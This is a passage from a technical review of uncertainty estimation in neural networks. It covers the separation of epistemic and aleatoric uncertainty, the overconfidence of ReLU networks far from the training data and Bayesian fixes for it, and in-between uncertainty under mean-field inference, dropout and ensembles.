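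The result also depends on how uncertainty is measured. In the six-algorithm study, the standard deviation of the class probability was roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average predicted probability. It therefore tends to peak where the classes are equally likely and approach zero where p is near 0 or 1. A band that contains the boundary between two classes could therefore show high uncertainty even with plenty of data.

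Small ensembles give noisy estimates of variance. If the networks' predictions follow a Gaussian, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 70% of the true variance with five networks and 20% with fifty. Averaging over many test inputs helps, but it does not remove errors that the inputs share, so the whole procedure needs to be repeated with several random seeds and several random choices of the ten returned examples. Adding models also helps little if they are alike. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), five output heads with different settings gave a better epistemic signal than fifteen identical ones.

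Calibration can change the measured epistemic uncertainty even when the data stays the same. The earlier pair of models, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, had 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps the average at 0.5 but lowers the epistemic uncertainty to 0.19 bits. If someone refits the temperature each time data returns to the band, part of the resulting curve may come from the temperature. Also reporting the uncalibrated results makes this effect visible.

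### Are the two estimates separate?

Tests of epistemic uncertainty assume that the estimate does more than follow aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh cast doubt on this assumption in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They split total entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts for twelve methods and correlated the two across test images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. When the two parts are this strongly correlated, high "epistemic" uncertainty inside a band could simply mean that the band contains ambiguous images.

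Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45 and concluded that the methods had failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. But they had no independent measure of epistemic uncertainty, so the 0.45 relies on the models' own estimates.

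Later work suggests that the correlation is weaker evidence against the estimates than it first appeared. De Jong and colleagues point out that if the true quantities rise together, accurate estimates must do so too. On CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the true components. On the synthetic answers of Wizgall and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.42 between the noise and the correct posterior variance and 0.36 between the ensemble's two estimates, so the ensemble did not overstate the correlation.

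The correlation also varies widely between applications. It was 0.91 in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) but 0.048 for the object-tracking estimates in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025). A low correlation is weak evidence by itself, since two columns of random numbers would also be uncorrelated.

Changing one source of uncertainty at a time is more informative. De Jong and colleagues varied the amount of training data with the labels intact, then shuffled labels with the inputs intact. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate correlated at 0.97 with the error caused by having less data and almost not at all with the error caused by label noise. The aleatoric estimate responded strongly to both. These correlations compare averages over four dataset sizes and four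 noise levels, so they don't show that the two estimates are separate for individual images.

The result also depends on how the networks were trained. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, the epistemic estimates were tiny and the two kinds of uncertainty were almost completely mixed.

The band test can use the same control, which keeps the number of returned examples fixed and randomizes some of their labels. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) offers a score for the outcome, the relative change in the epistemic estimate divided by the relative change in the aleatoric one. If added noise doubles the aleatoric estimate and raises the epistemic one by 10%, the ratio is 0.1. A ratio near zero means the epistemic estimate barely changes on average when noise is added. The ratio has to be read alongside the error, because noise can raise the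 epistemic estimate on some inputs and lower it on others without changing the average.

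## What happens to confidence far from all the training data?

In the six-algorithm study, networks with ReLU activations usually gave one class a probability close to 1 on points far outside the data. A theorem from 2018 explains this by showing that a ReLU network's probability for one class approaches 1 as an input moves off to infinity in almost any direction. In 2023 experiments on photographs and text, predictions instead drifted towards a constant, usually cautious guess as inputs became less familiar. Both results can be true of the same network because they concern different kinds of distance from the data.

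### Why a ReLU network ends up certain

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the confidence is sigmoid(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), where g is the higher logit minus the lower one.

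Each ReLU unit is either off or passes its input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these states, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into finitely many convex regions. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this to analyse inputs multiplied by larger and larger numbers, which move outwards along a ray from the origin. A ray that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others therefore grows without limit, and the probability of its class tends to 1.

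Suppose the two logits in that last region are 1 + 1.5d and 1 − 0.5d at distance d from the origin. The gap between them is 2d, so the confidence is 0.88 at a distance of 1, 0.98 at 2 and 0.99995 at 5. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves the gap, but the confidence still reaches 0.99995 at a distance of 10.

The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical slopes in all input dimensions within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this very weak, because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. The result also excludes a few directions, such as those parallel to the boundary between the two leading classes, along which the gap between the two classes' scores stays constant. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU activations, but it does not establish how far out the confidence becomes high.

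Some classifiers become uncertain far from the training data. In an RBF network, the hidden units' responses shrink toward zero with distance from the training points, so all logits approach zero and the class probabilities become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away an input must be for this to happen. If the response is exp(−r²) at distance r and the weights of two classes differ by at most 10 in total, both class probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55 for any input more than about 2.2 units from every training point.

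Many newer networks use smooth activations such as GELU in place of ReLU, and it was at first unclear whether the theorem's conclusion extends to them. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a GELU network and found that its output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

### How much a Bayesian correction helps

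An ordinary network uses a single set of weights, so its prediction ignores any uncertainty about the slopes of its logits. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analyses two-class ReLU networks whose weights have a Gaussian distribution, such as the one from a Laplace approximation. The logit gap at a given input is then approximately Gaussian too, with mean m and variance v, and the predicted probability is the sigmoid averaged over that Gaussian.

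This average has no exact formula, but the sigmoid closely resembles Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, if one rescales the input: sigmoid(z) ≈ Φ(z√(π/8)). The average of Φ over a Gaussian does have an exact formula. Converting the result back to a sigmoid gives

confidence ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

for a positive m. In the last region along a ray, m grows in proportion to the distance d. An error in the slope also produces an error in the gap that grows in proportion to d, so v grows in proportion to d². For large d the 1 under the root becomes negligible and d cancels out. With m = 2d and v = d², the fraction tends to 2/√(π/8) ≈ 3.19, and the confidence to 0.96. With v = 25d², the fraction tends to 0.64 and the confidence to 0.65.

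| Distance d | Single network | v = d² | v = 25d² | v = d² + d³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

Averaging over the weights therefore keeps the confidence below 1, but how far below depends on the covariance of the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is enough, which is what "just a bit" in their title refers to. Any Gaussian with some spread in every direction gives a limit below 1, even if it isn't a posterior, so the guarantee doesn't show that the uncertainty has anything to do with the data.

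Choosing a larger prior variance lowers the limit, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it also makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs.

By contrast, additional data raises the limiting confidence, even if it all comes from the familiar region. Suppose the trained weights stay the same while the training set grows 25-fold with more examples of the same kind. If the prior has little influence, the Laplace approximation's variance shrinks about 25-fold, from 25d² to d². The confidence at infinity rises from 0.65 to 0.96, although the network has seen no new data there, because data in one place constrains the slope everywhere, as with the straight-line prior.

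Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig soon proposed a stronger correction. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) traces the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units. Beyond the last switching point, every function the network can represent is linear, which limits the variance to quadratic growth. The remedy is to imagine infinitely many further ReLU units, spaced at regular intervals, each with a random weight. New units keep switching on as the input moves outwards, so the functions keep bending and their variance grows with d³. Because the mean still grows only with d, the fraction inside the sigmoid shrinks roughly as 1/√d, and the confidence tends to 1/C for C classes.

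Confidence can fall slowly with distance. In the last column of the table, it first rises slightly and is still 0.58 at a distance of 100. How quickly it falls in practice depends on the size of the added variance.

That variance is tiny near the origin, so adding it to an already trained network does not noticeably change predictions on familiar data, provided the data sits near the origin after centring and scaling. Because the variance measures distance from the centre, it would add almost nothing in an empty region in the middle of the data.

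Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied test images by increasingly large factors. With a last-layer Laplace approximation alone, confidence levelled off above the ideal value, most clearly on MNIST. With the extension, confidence reached the ideal value at fairly small factors. For ordinary unfamiliar images, adding variance based on the pixels had little effect, so they also added variance based on the features in the hidden layers. They measured FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images that are classified as familiar, averaged over five test sets.

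| Training data | Single network | Last-layer Laplace | With extension | With extension, tuned on noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

Fixing how confidence behaves infinitely far from the training data helped a lot on digits but, by itself, did almost nothing on the photographs in CIFAR-10. The gain on CIFAR-10 was larger when the tuning included noise images as examples of unfamiliar input, but that tuning slightly worsened calibration on familiar data.

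Some inputs, such as time, keep growing. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predicted a patient's disease stage from a brain scan, its date and the patient's earlier records. They extended the overconfidence result to long-term predictions and used a Bayesian last layer to reduce the problem. Their training scans date from 2005 to 2008 and their latest test scans from 2023 to 2025. The Bayesian version substantially improved the long-term predictions, although the two late test sets contain only 92 and 11 observations.

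### When the networks all agree

An ensemble might avoid the problem if its networks became certain of different classes. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied how ReLU classifiers behave as a single feature grows without limit, for example when one laboratory value in a patient's record becomes extreme. The highest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the total entropy and the mutual information all level off at fixed values, for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as well as for single networks. The proof assumes that in the last linear region every logit depends at least slightly on the growing feature. In one of their two-dimensional examples, about 6% of the plotted points violated this assumption.

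Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. Their theorem is weaker than this conclusion, because a fixed value can still be high. Each network normally becomes certain of one class, so the mutual information tends to the entropy of the networks' vote. With five networks and two classes, it tends to 0 bits if all five agree. It tends to 0.72 bits if they split four to one and 0.97 bits if they split three to two, and either value would be a clear warning.

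The theorem doesn't determine the outcome of the networks' vote, and Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the final value depends on the diversity of the networks. On a dataset of two interlocking crescents, an ordinary ensemble had large open-ended regions of constant certainty. These were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training pulls each network towards a different random set of weights.

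The networks are likely to agree wherever the training data contains a clear trend. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble whose networks have all learned that class A becomes more likely in some direction, but with slightly different slopes. Far along that direction, their logits differ more and more, while their probabilities for class A all approach 1. Suppose two networks have logit gaps of d and 3d at distance d. At d = 1, the gaps differ by 2, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95, and the mutual information is 0.07 bits. At d = 5, the gaps differ by 10, but the probabilities are 0.993 and almost 1, and the mutual information drops to 0.003 bits. The aleatoric estimate also vanishes, because each network is certain on its own.

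Certainty far from the training data can be reasonable. Heiss and colleagues give the example of electronic components tested between 10 and 120 °C, where every component above 100 °C failed. A component at 500 °C would clearly fail too, even though that temperature is far outside the data. They suggest that uncertainty should be moderate where a trend continues and higher in directions at right angles to it, unless knowledge of the subject justifies more certainty.

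JUCAL multiplies each network's deviation from the average logit by a constant. In the example, the two networks have gaps of d and 3d, which average 2d, so a constant of 3 changes the gaps to −d and 5d. The networks then favour opposite classes, and as d grows the mutual information tends to 1 bit instead of 0. With a constant below 2, it would still tend to 0. JUCAL chooses the constant by how well the ensemble predicts held-out data similar to the training data, which contains little direct evidence about what happens arbitrarily far away.

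Rocha and colleagues give an example in which the training data determines many of the answers far from it. The data comes from a radial chirp, a pattern of waves around a centre. A model that recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant test questions from the training data alone. Ensembles of networks were confidently wrong on those questions, while scores based on distance from the data ranked them as the most uncertain.

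### Unfamiliar photographs and the best constant guess

Few unfamiliar photographs are scaled-up versions of familiar ones. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied more ordinary shifts, such as photographs with added noise, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new users. They compared the networks' predictions with the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that gives the lowest training loss if a network ignores its input. For an ordinary classifier, this is the share of each class in the training set. For a network that predicts a number and its spread, it is the mean and variance of all the training answers.

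Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set is by training a small classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier gives to the correct source for images or texts from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. Across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers, predictions were generally closer to the constant solution on test sets with higher OOD scores.

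The networks' outputs did not all shrink towards zero as the shift grew. Shrinkage could explain a classifier's lower confidence, since logits near zero give every class a similar probability, but the networks that predict a number and its spread predicted a larger spread under greater shift.

In a trained network, each layer's weight matrix responds mainly to a few directions in its input space, and the features of familiar inputs tend to lie along those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie along them less, so multiplying by the weights makes them smaller. This shrinkage builds up across layers until, near the output, the input has little influence and the bias terms, which are the same for every input, dominate. When Kang and colleagues replaced the signal entering a late layer with zeros, the network's output was close to the optimal constant solution.

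Kang and colleagues also proved part of this for a simplified ReLU classifier. If the network is deep and wide enough, training makes each weight matrix respond almost entirely to a single direction. When the features at any layer have little component along that layer's direction, the final output is small. The proof doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs produce such features. Kang and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, and their measurements are consistent with it.

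Kang and colleagues found exceptions that fit the explanation. They altered images of digits with an adversarial attack, which changes pixels specifically to make the network fail. The small classifier could easily recognize the altered images, but the features grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the constant solution. The attack probably aligns the features with the weights. In a network that estimates age from faces, blurring the photographs moved predictions towards the constant solution, but adding random bright and dark pixels moved them away from it and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network mistakes uneven texture for wrinkles.

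The evidence is weaker for text than for images. Only one of the datasets is text, a collection of Amazon reviews, and Kang and colleagues amplified its shift by keeping only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would bring the predictions closer to the constant solution even if unfamiliarity had no effect. Results on reviews are also weak evidence of how language models respond to rarely covered subjects.

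A test set made up of one distinctive subgroup of the training data would receive a high OOD score, even if the network had learned that subgroup well. The trend is in averages over whole test sets, so the network can still assign high confidence to individual unfamiliar images.

### How both findings can hold

The theorem requires unbounded inputs, whereas pixel values have a maximum. Doubling the pixel values of a uniformly mid-grey image turns it white, and it can't be scaled any further. Hein and colleagues therefore say that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It applies even less to text, since words can't be scaled up. By contrast, the proof by Kang and colleagues covers only inputs with a norm of at most 1.

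Unfamiliar content can lower a network's confidence, and scaling up the input can raise it again. In a two-class ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 also multiplies the logit gap by 100. Suppose a familiar image has a gap of 6, which gives a confidence of 0.998. An unfamiliar image of the same brightness has a gap of only 0.6 and a confidence of 0.65, because its features mostly miss the directions the weights respond to. Multiplying that image's pixel values by 100 raises the gap to 60 and the confidence to almost 1. Biases would change the numbers at ordinary brightness, but their effect becomes negligible as the scale grows.

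Which effect dominates depends on how the new inputs differ from the training data. Tables of measurements can contain extreme values, such as a faulty sensor reading or a quantity in the wrong unit, and these come closest to the situation in the theorem. A photograph of an unfamiliar object differs from the training images in content, but its pixel values stay within the usual range.

More recent evidence is mostly indirect. In line with the theorem, Heiss and colleagues say it is very common, far from the data, for every network in an ensemble to be almost certain of some class.

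*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives a theoretical parallel to the constant guess in a different architecture, the tabular foundation model. These models are pretrained transformers that take a whole labelled table as input and predict the labels of new rows. The paper shows that if a new row is so unlike the training rows that the model's attention spreads evenly over them, the prediction no longer depends on the new row, so every such row receives the same class probabilities. The proof assumes this even spread of attention, and the constant prediction need not match the class frequencies.

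For photographs, predictions often stop drifting well before they reach the best constant guess. With ten equally common classes, that guess has a confidence of 0.1, but in 2020 Adlam and colleagues' trained network averaged 0.72 on house numbers.

Even if a network's output drifts all the way to the best constant guess, it does not always show uncertainty. If 95% of the training photographs show harmless moles, that guess gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95. A network that falls back on it for an unfamiliar lesion will have high confidence only because most of the training photographs showed harmless moles.

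Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training task so that the constant guess leads to a cautious action. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is −3.5, so a network that falls back on the averages abstains. On four image datasets, as the shift grew, these networks abstained more often and earned more than ordinary classifiers by a widening margin. The ordinary classifiers almost never abstained. The obvious alternative is an ordinary classifier that abstains below a confidence threshold, but the comparison included one only as an upper bound, calibrated on the unfamiliar test data itself.

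## What happens in gaps between groups of training data?

A model whose uncertainty simply grows with distance from the origin, as it did under the straight-line prior, can pass a test on distant inputs. It fails in a gap between two groups of training points, because the gap is often closer to the origin than the groups are. A model that handles the gap well is less confident there than at either group. Researchers call this higher uncertainty "in-between uncertainty".

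Some confidence in a gap can be justified, because every function that fits the data must pass through both groups. With a long length scale, even exact inference with the squared-exponential kernel left almost no uncertainty halfway between two observations. A convincing test for overconfidence therefore needs either a near-exact posterior for the same model or test data on which the model turns out to be wrong. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) used both in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

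### Two clusters on a sine wave

In one experiment, researchers used several methods to fit a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to noisy observations of a sine wave at two separate clusters of inputs. HMC, the near-exact reference, gave narrow error bars at the clusters and wider ones between them. Mean-field variational inference gave error bars that were about as narrow in the gap as at the data. Both methods used the same network, so the approximation caused the loss of uncertainty in the gap.

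A Gaussian with full covariance, which lets the weights depend on one another, did widen in the gap but was slightly too uncertain at the data. The linearized Laplace approximation got both regions right. It keeps the Gaussian of the usual Laplace approximation, with covariance Σ, but treats the output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. The variance at an input x becomes

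g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x)

where g(x) lists how strongly the output at x responds to each weight. Drawing weights from the same Gaussian and running the actual network with them worked far worse, with error bars that filled the whole plot. Linearizing is a further approximation, but it seems to make up for the poor fit of the Gaussian. It has its own problems. The cost grows with the cube of the number of weights, and with ReLU units the uncertainty jumps abruptly from one input to the next.

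### Gap splits of real datasets

Researchers often compare regression methods on a set of small datasets from the UCI repository, a public archive. The usual test set is a random sample, so most test points have training points all around them. Foong and colleagues made harder train-test splits, called gap splits. For each input feature, they sorted the data by that feature, set aside the middle third for testing and trained on the outer two thirds. A dataset with 14 features has 14 gap splits.

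They scored each method by its average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that it gives to the correct answer. For a Gaussian prediction, an error of z predicted standard deviations costs z²/2, so the score collapses when a method is both wrong and confident. It did so on two of the nine datasets: energy, about the heating needs of buildings, and naval, about the condition of ship engines. These are the scores for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units:

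| Method | Energy, random test set | Energy, gap | Naval, random test set | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | −1.1 | −105 | 5.5 | −260 |
| Mean-field | −0.8 | −100 | 5.8 | −385 |
| Full-covariance Gaussian | −1.8 | −9.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Laplace, sampled | −2.8 | −14 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Laplace, linearized | −0.8 | −6.5 | 6.4 | −16 |

A score of −385 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 predicted standard deviations. With ReLU units, mean-field inference scored −1,962 on the naval gaps, which corresponds to about 63 predicted standard deviations. On the naval data, mean-field inference did worse than a single network with no weight uncertainty.

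Foong and colleagues favour linearized Laplace because it was the only method that both did well on the random test sets and avoided catastrophic failure in the gaps. Its score of −16 on naval is still poor, with errors typically 6 to 7 times the predicted standard deviation. The full-covariance Gaussian and sampled Laplace did better there but much worse on the random test set.

The energy averages are very uncertain because results varied enormously between splits. On the other seven datasets, mean-field inference and linearized Laplace performed about equally well, so removing the middle third of a feature often does little harm. HMC was run only on the sine data, so it is unknown how the exact posterior would have done on energy and naval.

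### A limit that training cannot remove

A follow-up by Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proves that some of these methods cannot represent in-between uncertainty, however one trains them. The theorems concern ReLU networks with one hidden layer:

f(x) = b + Σ wᵢ φ(aᵢ(x))

Here φ is the ReLU, aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, wᵢ is that unit's output weight and b is a bias. The proof for Monte Carlo dropout assumes that dropout switches off hidden units but not inputs.

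1. The first layer is then the same on every run, so aᵢ(x) is a fixed number for a given x. The only randomness is whether unit i contributes. With dropout probability p, its output weight is 0 with probability p and Wᵢ otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p)Wᵢ².
2. Units drop out independently, so their variances add up: Var f(x) = Σ p(1 − p) Wᵢ² φ(aᵢ(x))².
3. The function φ(a)² is 0 for negative a and a² for positive a. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph.
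4. Along any straight line through the input space, aᵢ(x) changes at a constant rate, so φ(aᵢ(x))² is convex in x as well.
5. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex. The variance of the network's output is therefore convex in x.

On the line between two points, a convex function is never larger than the greater of its values at those points. A convex variance that is 0.01 at both clusters is therefore at most 0.01 everywhere on the line between them, however far apart they are. The proof does not depend on training, so a better optimizer or a different prior would not remove this limit.

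For mean-field inference the first layer is random too, and the bound is slightly looser. Let r lie on the line segment between p and q. Then

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

if either of two conditions holds:

- the segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q;
- the segment crosses a plane on which one input feature is zero, at right angles, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q.

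If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, the variance at such a point is at most 0.02, however wide the gap. The standard deviation there is therefore at most 41% higher than at the clusters.

How much of the gap the bound covers depends on where the clusters lie. In one dimension, it covers the whole gap between clusters at −1 and 1, but if the clusters are at −1 and 5, it covers only the part between −1 and 1. The first case is closer to common practice, because people usually centre their inputs before training. Foong and colleagues found similar overconfidence in five dimensions, along lines between random pairs of clusters that the theorem does not cover.

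The proof splits the variance into two parts. The part due to the output weights is convex, as before. The other part is a sum over hidden units, because their incoming weights are independent. Each unit's contribution grows steadily towards one side of the origin and is at least as large there as at the mirror-image point on the other side. Its value at r therefore cannot exceed its value at the endpoint on that side. That endpoint is p for some units and q for others, so the bound adds the two variances.

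As a check, they trained networks of this kind directly to reproduce a variance curve with a bump in the middle, without fitting them to any data. Both approximations gave too little variance near the origin and too much further out.

### Why independent weights lose the uncertainty

Foong and colleagues explain the problem with a small network whose output bends at a "kink". A simpler version uses one hidden unit, whose function is zero up to a kink at k ≥ 0 and then rises with slope s. If the data consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the function fits whenever s(1 − k) = 1. One solution has its kink at 0 and a slope of 1, and another has its kink at 0.5 and a slope of 2. Both fit the data exactly, but in the gap at x = 0.5 the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.

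If the two solutions are equally likely, the variance is 0.06 at x = 0.5 and zero at the data points. Drawing the kink and the slope independently from the same values produces some functions with a kink at 0 and a slope of 2, which miss the second data point by a wide margin. The variance becomes 0.30 at that data point and 0.17 in the gap, when it should be larger in the gap. Mean-field training can restore the fit only by reducing the variation in the weights, which also removes most of the uncertainty in the gap.

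HMC samples all the weights together, so a sample with a later kink can also have a steeper slope. The limiting Gaussian process describes function values directly, so it has no separate weights to treat as independent. Dependence between weights adds covariance terms to the variance formula. These terms can be negative, so they can cancel the variance at the data while leaving it in the gap.

Foong and colleagues isolated this cause by fixing the first layer of a ReLU network and varying only how they treated the output weights. The variance was convex when they treated these weights as independent, but it rose in the gap when they used exact inference, which keeps the correlations between the weights.

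A convex variance isn't always a mistake, because exact inference on a straight-line model also produces one. Foong and colleagues therefore compared the approximations with exact inference for the same ReLU model, using two clusters of data in the plane centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). HMC and the limiting Gaussian process gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty near the origin than at the clusters. Mean-field inference and dropout gave as little uncertainty in the gap as at the clusters.

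This seems to conflict with D'Angelo and Henning's poor result for the ReLU kernel on two clusters, but the priors were very different. For one hidden layer, Foong and colleagues used a weight variance of 16, while D'Angelo and Henning used 1 and placed their clusters twice as far from the origin. With a single noise-free observation at each cluster centre, the exact variance at the origin is 5.4 in the first setting and 0.35 in the second. Both settings leave some uncertainty in the gap, but the amount depends heavily on the prior.

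### Deeper networks

In principle, a second hidden layer removes the limit. Foong and colleagues prove that, over any closed and bounded region of inputs, mean-field and dropout networks with two hidden layers can simultaneously approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function arbitrarily closely.

For mean-field inference, the construction uses two units in the second hidden layer. All weights up to this layer have almost no variance, so both units compute nearly fixed functions of x. The first unit supplies the desired mean. The second computes √h(x), where h(x) is the desired variance. Its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds h(x) to the output variance without changing the mean. The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input, but not how the outputs at different inputs vary together.

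The result for dropout again requires that dropout is not applied to the inputs. If it is, a network with a single input feature sometimes receives no information about x and returns the same output for every x. For such a network with a dropout rate of 5%, if the standard deviation of the predictions is below 0.1 at two inputs, the mean predictions at those inputs can differ by at most 1.26, regardless of the network's depth.

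Training may not find a good solution even when one exists. Foong and colleagues tested networks with one to ten hidden layers on the two clusters in the plane, dividing the standard deviation of the exact Gaussian process by that of each approximation. Both approximations were often about ten times too confident between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them. Adding layers didn't help. HMC, which they could run only for one and two hidden layers, agreed closely with the Gaussian process.

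The optimizer might have missed the good solutions. To test this, researchers trained two-layer networks to copy the mean and variance of the exact posterior, including the bump, then gradually switched to the ordinary training objective. The bump disappeared as training moved away from the good solution, so the objective is at least partly responsible. It rewards fitting the data and penalizes weight distributions that are far from the prior, and this penalty can be very large for solutions that copy the exact posterior.

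### Choosing which data to label

Overconfidence in gaps can harm active learning, where a model's own uncertainty determines which examples to label next. Foong and colleagues tested active learning on the naval dataset, which has 11,934 points and 14 features. Each model started with five labelled points. At each of 50 steps, it received the label of the point with the highest predicted variance and was retrained from scratch. The table compares the final test error with the error when points were chosen at random. A model that always predicts the average would score about 1.

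| Method | 1 hidden layer, active | 1 hidden layer, random | 4 hidden layers, active | 4 hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Active learning cut the Gaussian process's error to a third. With one hidden layer, the mean-field network did about six times worse with active learning than with random choice, and hardly better than predicting the average. Active learning did less harm to deeper networks, but the largest improvement with either approximation was about 10%, for dropout with three hidden layers.

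The naval data forms clusters, some near the origin and some far out. The shallow mean-field network selected no points from the clusters nearest the origin and far too many from the outer ones. By the end, it was most confident about the inner clusters it had never sampled and least confident about the outer clusters it had sampled heavily, as one would expect from the theorem. Dropout failed for a different reason. Its uncertainty stayed high at clusters where it already had many labels, so it kept sampling from them.

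They chose this dataset because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so it shows how the failure happens but not how common it is. Most of the variation in the data is also along a single direction, so many points lie roughly between others.

### Newer evidence

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why mean-field inference can be too confident in the gap and not confident enough at the data. The paper studies models that are linear in their weights, for which the exact posterior can be computed. It proves that if the mean-field variance is too low in some directions of the input space, it must be too high in others. Under a prior that treats all directions alike, the variance is too high on average at the training inputs.

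Suppose there are two inputs, the prior variance of each weight is 1, and all the data lies along the diagonal. The exact posterior variance might be 0.01 along the diagonal and 1 at right angles to it. The mean-field variance is then about 0.02 in both directions, which is twice the correct value along the diagonal and a fiftieth of the correct value at right angles to it. With 100 inputs, the mean-field variance is about 0.5 in every direction, which is 50 times the correct value along the diagonal and half the correct value at right angles to it.

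Odgers and colleagues also fitted such models, with 500 radial basis functions, to UCI datasets from which they had held out part of one feature's range. They then looked for the scaling factor that made the mean-field variance best match the exact posterior. This factor was below one for test points similar to the training data. It was always larger in the held-out range, and often above one. No single factor can correct the variance in both regions, so calibrating it on familiar data could make overconfidence in a gap worse.

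One remedy is to keep the dependence between weights. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) builds a fully correlated posterior from two sets of directions in weight space. The first set changes the function where there is training data, and the second changes it elsewhere. Varying the weights along the second set could, in principle, increase the uncertainty in a gap without worsening the fit on either side.

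In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles on the gap splits. In one type of ensemble, each member adds a trainable network to a fixed random function. Training makes the network cancel the random function at the data points, and the remainder elsewhere serves as the uncertainty. They drew the random functions either from ReLU networks or from sums of cosines that approximate a squared-exponential kernel.

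On a synthetic curve with three tight clusters of data, the ReLU version had low uncertainty between the clusters, even though its predictions there were wrong. An ordinary ensemble, with each member trained on a random reweighting of the data, did the same. The random ReLU functions were nearly straight lines over this range, so cancelling them at the clusters also cancelled most of their variation in between. The cosine functions varied on a shorter scale, and their uncertainty remained in the gaps.

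One experiment on the gap splits of eight UCI datasets measured how well uncertainty separated familiar points from gap points whose errors were larger than those of 90% of the familiar points. The average AUROC was 0.73 for the ordinary ensemble, 0.75 for the ReLU version and 0.84 for the cosine version with the best length scale tested. Doubling that length scale lowered the cosine version's average to 0.80. The benefit also varied across datasets. Compared with the ordinary ensemble, the cosine version raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.91 on the power dataset but only from 0.58 to 0.60 on kin8nm, a dataset from a simulated robot arm.

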